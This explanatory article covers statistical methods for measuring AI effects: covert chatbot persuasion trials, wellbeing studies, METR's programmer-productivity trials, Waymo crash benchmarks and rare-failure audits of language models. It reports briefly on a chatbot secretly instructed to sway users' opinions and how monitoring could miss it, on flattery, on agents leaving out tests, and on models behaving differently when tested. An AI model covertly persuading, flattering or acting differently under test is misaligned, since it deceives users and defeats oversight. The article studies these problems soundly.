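Open persuasion may also work less well when people already have firm views. In trials reported by PsyPost, a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale.

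### Why it helps to ask people beforehand

Suppose researchers ask people to rate a policy from 0 to 100, and the answers have a standard deviation of 30. By Lehr's rule, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect requires

n = 16 × (30 ÷ 1)² = 14,400 people per group

Most of that variation comes from opinions people held long before the trial. One person would have answered 80 and another 20 whatever the chatbot did. If the researchers ask the same question before the trial, they can predict each person's later answer and look only at how far the real answer departs from the prediction. When the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the departures have only 1 − r² of the original variance, so

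n = 16 × (1 − r²) × (30 ÷ 1)²

With a correlation of 0.8, this comes to about 5,200 people per group. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 10,800, so a weak predictor doesn't reduce the sample size much. Researchers could instead subtract each person's first answer from the second, which would take 5,760 people per group at a correlation of 0.8. But if the correlation is below 0.5, subtraction makes the result less precise than ignoring the first answer.

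Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measurements of each person's opinion, and their standard error was 0.018 standard deviations. The social media test had slightly more participants but no such adjustment, and its standard error was about 0.038. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that Velez and colleagues would have needed four or five times as many participants to get the same precision without the earlier measurements.

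Even this trial was small for the effect it tested. If the true effect is 0.034 standard deviations, an ordinary two-sided test would detect it only about half the time. The hypothetical vote is a cruder measure because it doesn't register a shift from strong to mild opposition. A rough calculation from the vote measure's standard error suggests that the researchers would have needed about 38,000 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point swing.

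### Whether an overseer would notice

Someone monitoring only chatbot usage would have missed the covert persuasion. The covert group sent about as many messages as the other participants and trusted the chatbot about as much. In the final survey, they agreed more strongly that it was biased (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points), and they were slightly less inclined to keep using it. The researchers could detect these differences only because they had a control group. Users had noticed GPT-4o's flattery without a control group, but that change was much larger.

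Reading the chatbot's responses would be far cheaper. If it brings up basic income in 3.4% of conversations, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 97% chance of seeing at least one example (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). One example proves little, but the auditor could give the same prompts to an earlier version of the chatbot and compare the answers. Velez and colleagues suggest audits of this kind. Auditing would be harder if the chatbot never brought up a subject and only chose its facts selectively when asked.

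The trial should reassure anyone who feared that a company could quietly reverse its users' opinions. The researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm views, paid people to use the chatbot and steered them toward economic topics, yet they can rule out a swing of more than about 4 points. Ordinary use gives few chances for political persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in a week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. They expect the effect to be even smaller in a prominent election, although a company that trained its model to persuade, rather than just instructing it, might have a larger effect.

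The trial is less reassuring for someone responsible for the fairness of an election. If two million voters in a state use the same chatbot, and it moves one in every hundred from one candidate to the other, 20,000 votes switch and the margin changes by 40,000. The trial doesn't exclude an effect three times as large. A paragraph of secret instructions also costs a company almost nothing, so, like a cheap ad, it could be worth using even if its effect on each person were tiny. Across 100 million users, the trial's interval runs from 1.6 million people moved away from the view the company wanted to 3.7 million moved toward it. That rules out mass conversion, but a shift well inside the interval could decide a close election. An overseer who measured only opinions would need an experiment with tens of thousands of people to detect such a shift.

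### Wellbeing and the people who choose to use chatbots more

Studies of wellbeing also have to deal with selection bias, because people choose how much to use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

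In their revised paper, the researchers report no significant effects of any of these conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in, but the researchers had not randomized the amount of use. A man whose marriage ends during the second week will probably talk to the chatbot more and feel lonelier, even if the chatbot does him no harm. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

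It also doesn't rule out small differences between the conditions. If a third of the participants used each kind of text or voice, Lehr's rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two of them, or 0.13 if earlier answers correlated at 0.8 with later ones.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found no effect on wellbeing either, but with much greater precision. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for five to ten minutes of conversation every weekday for four weeks. The difference in emotional health between the warmer and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social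 health, which covers loneliness and contact with other people, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These results rule out all but small average differences, at least over a month.

The warmer versions still raised users' sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by about the same amount. The researchers also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they consider a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more will develop this pattern. Among 100 million users that would be more than four million people, though the evidence for the difference is modest (p = 0.025, one-sided). The average effect on emotional health was zero, so an overseer who looked only at that average would miss these people.

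Kirk and colleagues also randomized the subject of the conversations. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations, 0.01 to 0.11) than those who discussed politics. 404 Media describes a trial with new college students in which texting a random person significantly affected loneliness but talking to a chatbot did not.

Observational studies can follow people for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, about a year apart and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the missing people, but because they hadn't randomized chatbot use, the correction can't show whether the chatbot made users unhappy or unhappy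 people kept using it.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and few of their conversations concerned relationships.

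The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). By a rough calculation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19. The two-week group also saw more people in person. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, broader wellbeing or working time. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

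The result is consistent with the other two trials because they compared different ways of using a chatbot, and a chatbot might take the place of human company whether its voice is warm or cold. But the evidence is less reliable than in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The participants knew which group they were in, and those who complied for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day. They had all agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may not have taken part.

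More people also dropped out of the one-day group, where 74% finished, compared with 86% of the two-week group. Dropout could explain the whole effect only if the extra people who left ended up roughly 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, and the researchers got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but a smaller difference could explain part of the effect.

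### When users influence each other

Some participants in the two-week group asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. The people they asked also got some company, which the trial didn't count. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. When this happens, comparing individuals misses part of the effect.

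Suppose a chatbot moves each user's opinion by 1 point, and people also move by half of the average change among their friends. If a company tests the chatbot on a random half of a town, the users move by 1 point directly and about a quarter of a point through their friends. The control group also moves by about a quarter of a point, because half of their friends are users. The company therefore measures a difference of 1 point, but opinions would move by 1.5 points if everyone had the chatbot, ignoring further rounds of influence. If the participants are instead strangers scattered across the country, the control group is unaffected, but the company still measures a difference of 1 point because it doesn't measure the effect on the users' friends.

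Interference can also make an effect look too large. If a chatbot helps some job applicants write better letters, they may get jobs that would have gone to people in the control group. Once every applicant has the chatbot, that advantage disappears.

Researchers can capture more of the total effect by randomizing whole towns or schools, as eBay did with whole advertising markets. This takes many more people, because residents of the same town tend to resemble each other. The number needed is multiplied by

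1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each town and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in opinions that lies between towns. With 1,000 people per town and a share of just 1%, the multiplier is about 11. Detecting a 1-point effect would then take about 158,000 people per group instead of 14,400, or 5,200 with a good prior measurement. Even an experiment that large would miss any influence that spreads online from one town to another.

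## Trials of whether AI tools speed up programmers

AI companies train coding models largely on whether their code passes automated tests. Companies that pay for these models want useful work done sooner, but code that passes every test can still take hours to fix. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized experiment on how long programmers take to finish real tasks with and without AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools, but considers the result unreliable because so many programmers objected to working without AI.

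### A coin flip for each task

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, the programmer could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers completed 246 tasks and reported how long each one took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

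Because the programmers defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. Many earlier experiments counted output instead. For example, *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments in which 4,867 programmers completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise when people only split the same work into smaller pieces.

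The table applies the predictions and the result to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' prediction | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

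The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, or from 61 to 83 minutes. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against the 24% saving the programmers expected than for a slowdown as large as 19%.

The programmers were quite good at predicting how long tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they misjudged how much AI affected those times, perhaps because nobody saw the same task done both with and without AI. The researchers used the predictions to reduce noise, much as Velez and colleagues used people's earlier opinions. The adjustment changed the result considerably because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. Without it, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

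Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

### Few programmers, familiar code and early tools

The sample was small, and the 16 programmers were unusual. They knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code.

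Inexperience with Cursor may not explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used it before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five, but had too little data to test any of them reliably.

The tools are also long out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about programmers today. The paper also reports a more lasting observation about AI agents, which work through a task with little supervision. Agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the main part of a task working, but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checked only the main part would have counted these as successes, even though somebody still had to finish the work.

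### Why the second trial was harder to run

METR began its second trial in August 2025 and paid programmers $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. Those 10 took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

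Neither result is statistically significant, but by a rough calculation, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is larger than chance would usually produce. The newer tools probably helped more, unless the 10 programmers who returned differed from the six who didn't.

METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than these figures. A growing share of programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

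Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts 60 of them to nine hours each and the other 40 to three, which reduces the total from 1,000 hours to 660, a saving of 34%. If the programmer submits only the first 60 to the trial, it will measure a saving of 10%. A fair coin flip still decides which of those tasks use AI, so 10% is correct for them, but it is far too low for the programmer's work as a whole.

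The trial also underestimates the speedup if the people who gain most from AI stay away. The lower pay probably made this worse.

The argument that the bias runs in this direction assumes that programmers know where AI helps them. They were wrong about its average effect in the first trial, and some said working with AI was less tiring, which is a reason to refuse to give it up even if it saves no time. But they could still know which tasks AI is best at, despite being wrong about the average.

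Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This undermines the randomization, because the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too short, and AI would again look less useful than it is. Other programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task took.

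An online reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speedup of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and programmers, and of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to produce a high estimate. These estimates give a rough idea of how much selection might matter, but the data can't show how long the missing tasks would have taken.

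### More code, but not clearly more finished work

Companies have records on far more programmers than METR could recruit. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. Over the next four months, these engineers merged 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into a project) than the researchers would have expected from the records of engineers who used neither tool. The interval around this estimate is 14.5% to 33.7%.

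To check for a difference before the tools arrived, the researchers, who all work for Microsoft, repeated the analysis with a pretend starting date in October 2025 and found none. The result could still be biased, because the engineers chose whether to use the tools, and those with a lot of code to write that spring had more reason to start.

Individual engineers also merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. This comparison has the same weakness as eBay's ad records, in which spending rose on days when people were shopping anyway. An engineer on vacation, for example, neither uses the tools nor merges pull requests. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this result as an association, not proof of an effect.

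Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked work beyond the writing of code at 718 firms, comparing those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased the lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of resolved issues, meaning pieces of work whose code had gone into use, did not rise significantly, and the estimates exclude an increase of more than 12%. Reviewing had become a bottleneck, since reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

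A manager who counted lines of code would therefore have overestimated the gain in finished work by a factor of at least 2.5. The agents may still have been a good purchase, because even an increase well below 12% could be worth more than they cost.

### What people say AI saves them

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech collaborated on the study.

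A survey like this is good evidence of what scientists do and believe. Nearly half said they used AI every day and put most of the time they saved into more research. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI's output and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which suggests that the next delays will come from checking and testing. Asking the same questions every year would show whether the answers change.

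The survey can't establish that AI saves seven hours, because each scientist has to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. METR's programmers made this kind of guess about tasks they had recently finished, and were wrong by 39 percentage points. An error that large would be about 16 hours in a 40-hour week, more than twice the saving the scientists reported. The scientists may have guessed much better, since they had newer tools and different work, but the survey has no control group to check their guesses against.

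People also use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard. Suppose it takes one hour with AI, would have taken ten without it, and is worth two hours of the researcher's time. The researcher could truthfully report that AI saved nine hours. But the researcher would not have built the dashboard without AI, so the gain is the two hours it is worth minus the hour spent on it, or one hour.

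For this reason, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, rather than its speed. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much value with AI, and METR sees reasons to be skeptical of gains that large. Asking about value addresses the dashboard problem, but respondents still have to imagine what they would have achieved without AI.

### How to keep a control group

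Once a system is in common use, few people still work without it. Among quantitative social scientists surveyed by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

Without a control group, researchers often have to compare the present with the past. In the fall of 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't easily check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the main evidence behind METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in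 October 2026* (2026).

A staggered rollout provides a temporary control group. A company could give a new tool to a random half of its teams in January and to the rest in April, then compare the two halves in between. No team has to give up a tool it already uses. But the comparison ends in April, so it can't measure effects that take a year to appear. Chen and Stratton also used differences in timing, but the firms chose their own dates, so the method works only if early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends. They argue that this is plausible because legal and security approval takes much longer at some firms than at others.

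Researchers can also randomize encouragement, such as a free subscription, and leave everyone free to use the tool or not. They then calculate

effect of using the tool = difference in results ÷ difference in use

Suppose 60% of the people who get the offer use the tool, compared with 40% of the others, and the first group finishes 3% more work. If the offer affects work only by changing who uses the tool, the tool's effect is 3% ÷ 0.2, or 15%, for people who use it only because of the offer. Researchers have to detect a difference of 3% instead of 15%, which by Lehr's rule takes 25 times as many people.

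Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial in which the company gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. The trial could easily have missed an effect on papers, because six months is a short time to finish one and the control group also used AI. For data analysis, 42% of the scientists with free access used AI, compared with 35% of the control group. Scientists who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more research than those who had not, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

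Paying people to work without the tool gives a more direct comparison, as Zhao and colleagues did when they paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. The payment has to be high enough to attract the people who value the tool most. If each task takes two hours, 800 tasks cost $80,000 at METR's lower rate and $240,000 at its higher one. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay. Even then, a trial would measure what people lose by giving up AI, which may be more than they gained by adopting it, because people who have relied on it for a year may be out of practice without it.

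Researchers can avoid these problems by using an older version of the system as the control. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone got an AI tool, so nobody had a reason to refuse, and because METR chose the task, nobody could hold back the ones where AI helps most. But the result doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. If an earlier trial had found that Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working alone, METR could multiply the two figures to estimate a speedup of 2.7 times for Fable 5, but only if both trials used similar people and tasks.

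## Driverless cars and the measurement of rare harm

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had traveled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. It publishes no such comparison for deaths, because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In November, California barred the cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone, although they hit nobody.

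### The rule of three

The rule of three comes from a short calculation. If an event has the same small chance p of happening in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no events at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that an overseer can't rule out at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

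p = 3 ÷ n

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive

n = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

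The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. By the same method, the company would need about 435 million miles if one person died and 580 million if two did. Cars safer than human drivers would also often fail the test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance.

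Measuring the death rate precisely takes far longer. The margin of error for a count of x deaths is about 1.96 ÷ √x of the count, so a 20% margin requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would have to drive even further to reach 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence.

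### Why injuries are measurable and deaths are not

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo has had enough of them to compare its rate with that of human drivers. The counts in this table come from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals are rough calculations that treat the human rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
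|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

For deaths alone, the expected number is tiny. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's driving from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. In the same areas and years, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, not counting freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles. (It is higher than RAND's figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash.)

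Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that period and had no fatal crashes. At the human rate, they would have had 1.1. But cars only as safe as human drivers would still have had a 33% chance of having none. If the same rate applies to all 271 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. The difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo's cars had been in no more than one.

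### How the human benchmark is built

Nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo or to human drivers, so a benchmark has to replace the control group. Waymo starts with police-recorded crashes in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets and divides the number by the miles such vehicles drove there.

It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Someone who compared Waymo's cars with the one-in-200 figure would think they were twice as dangerous as they are.

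Waymo must report even minor crashes to the federal government, whereas human drivers often don't call the police. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, by a rough calculation.

Waymo also weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. After these adjustments, the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because it has no suitable mileage data for human drivers.

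Teoh and colleagues dealt with unreported crashes differently. They read the federal reports on Waymo and other driverless vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that test, even with the doubtful cases included. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

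The benchmark for human drivers was 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 3.77 in Waymo's analysis. But the IIHS researchers also counted fewer crashes for Waymo, so the percentage reduction was almost the same. The results for single cities agree less well. In San Francisco, injury crashes were 76% lower in the IIHS study and 90% lower in Waymo's analysis. Both analyses depend on mileage that Waymo reports itself.

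### Who disputes the comparison

Most critics accept that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where the cars have driven, but question how much more the data can show. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The president of IIHS says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale."

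Empty cars account for part of the reduction in injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%.

The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. That is appropriate if a Waymo ride replaces a trip by an average driver. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi driven by a sober professional, the true effect is probably smaller. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxis.

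Selection bias could therefore make the cars look safer than they are, just as it made eBay's ads look more effective than they were. But the measured effect is much larger for the cars. Waymo's human benchmark for injuries would have to be 5.6 times too high to account for the whole reduction, whereas in advertising a tiny difference between groups can be larger than the effect of the ads.

Waymo's effect on a city's total number of injury crashes also depends on how its passengers would otherwise have traveled. If its cars have 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, they reduce the total as long as more than 18% of their miles replace miles that people would have driven. Trips that replace a train ride, and the empty miles between passengers, only add crashes.

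### New software and new roads

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who warns that Waymo's software and vehicles are constantly changing. Many of the 271 million miles come from versions no longer in use.

Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March and 271 million by the end of June, so it was driving roughly four million a week. Suppose it installs new software and wants to show, by the rule of three, that the new version is no worse than a human driver. Using Waymo's benchmarks, it would need about 0.8 million miles without any injury, which would take less than two days. For serious injuries it would need 14 million miles, or three to four weeks. For deaths, RAND's 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

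Waymo pools data from its releases because splitting the data would reduce statistical power, but a pooled rate can hide a recent change. If the injury rate had doubled for the last 10 million miles, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the overall rate would have risen only to about 0.70.

The older miles can serve as evidence that the company knows how to make safe cars. A researcher who revisited RAND's problem argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that the conclusion then depends heavily on how confident people were before the driving began. Suppose a new car will cause either 0.5 or 3 deaths per 100 million miles. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who started 50% sure it was the safer kind should be about 92% sure, and someone who started 90% sure should be about 99% sure. Much of that confidence has to come from engineering and simulation,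 and a software update can reduce it.

Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, but the company began taking passengers onto California's freeways in November 2025. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and in June filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. After it resumed the rides, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on November 5, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

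On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier fixes, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides everywhere. Later that month, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

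Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets include few or no closed freeway lanes. Even freeway miles would be a poor measure of this risk. If a car meets a closed lane once every 10,000 freeway miles, it meets only 100 in a million miles. Even if it handled all 100 without a mistake, the upper bound on its failure rate, by the rule of three, would still be 3% per closed lane.

The injury data and the ban are therefore consistent, because Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle one dangerous situation badly. The DMV also had good reason not to wait for a crash. Entering a work zone is a proxy for hurting a road worker. Nobody knows how often one leads to the other, but the cars enter work zones often enough for a regulator to notice. As Altman and Bland warned, an absence of recorded harm is a weak reason for ignoring a suspected hazard.

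### From miles to conversations

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose a developer wants to show that its chatbot gives a certain dangerous answer in fewer than one in 10 million conversations. It needs

n = 3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million

test conversations without a failure. If a billion people then have one conversation a day each, a rate of one in 10 million still means 100 dangerous answers a day, or 36,500 a year.

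A computer can produce 30 million conversations, but somebody has to judge them. At a minute each, reading them would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. A developer would probably use another language model to judge them. If that model catches only half of the failures, the developer needs 60 million conversations instead of 30 million. If it also raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 conversations, people will have to check 60,000 false alarms.

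Real judges disagree by far more than that. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge the same 120 conversations, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might have deceived a simulated user. The judges rated 80%, 82% and 95% of the conversations acceptable. The first two nearly agreed on the total but disagreed about 26 conversations, and both objected to only 10. Replacing the simulated user also raised the acceptable share from 82% to above 90%. An overseer who wants to measure a failure rate of one in 10 million first needs a much more exact definition of failure than these judges had.

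The test conversations also have to resemble real ones. Waymo's cars drive in real traffic, but the developer of an AI model has to guess what a billion people will ask it. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

After release, a system that handled a billion conversations a day would reach 30 million in about 43 minutes. A developer that monitored them could quickly measure the failure rate, much as Waymo measures injuries, but by then some users would already have received the dangerous answer.

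### Predicting rare failures from more common ones

A developer can also try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in its tests. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each question has its own chance of producing a dangerous answer. The developer can estimate this chance, even when it is very small, from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a dangerous answer.

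Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest such chance in a set of questions grows predictably as the set gets larger. They could therefore forecast failures for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as those they had tested.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. The riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. A developer that asked all 100,000 questions once would almost certainly see no failures. But if the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100 million questions will produce a dangerous answer one time in ten.

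The forecast assumes that users' questions come from the same mix as the test questions and that the pattern continues beyond the tested range. Both assumptions can fail. If someone finds a way around the model's safeguards and posts it online, thousands of people may copy it, which no one could have predicted from a sample of ordinary questions.

It is similarly hard to use injuries to predict deaths from driverless cars. Deaths may not fall by the same 82% as injury crashes, because Waymo's injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections but by only 48% in rear-end collisions. The change in deaths depends on which kinds of crash kill people, and on whether driverless cars have fatal crashes of a kind that human drivers don't.

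### Audits that choose their cases as they go

An auditor who tests a chatbot with random questions wastes most of the effort on harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot fails only on one kind of question, which makes up one in a million of the questions users ask. If it fails on 10% of the questions of that kind, its overall failure rate is one in 10 million. An auditor would need to ask about 30 million random questions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but one who suspects this kind of question would need to ask only about 30 of them.

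Auditors who work this way choose each case after seeing the last result and stop when they like, which invalidates ordinary significance tests. Someone who keeps checking the p-value will eventually get a significant result by chance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating the audit as a series of bets.

Suppose a developer claims that its model answers at least 90% of questions correctly in every sufficiently large group of questions. The auditor starts with $1 and bets that the true figure for some group is 70%. Each answer multiplies the auditor's money by the probability of that result at 70% divided by its probability at 90%:

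- a correct answer multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 0.78
- a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3

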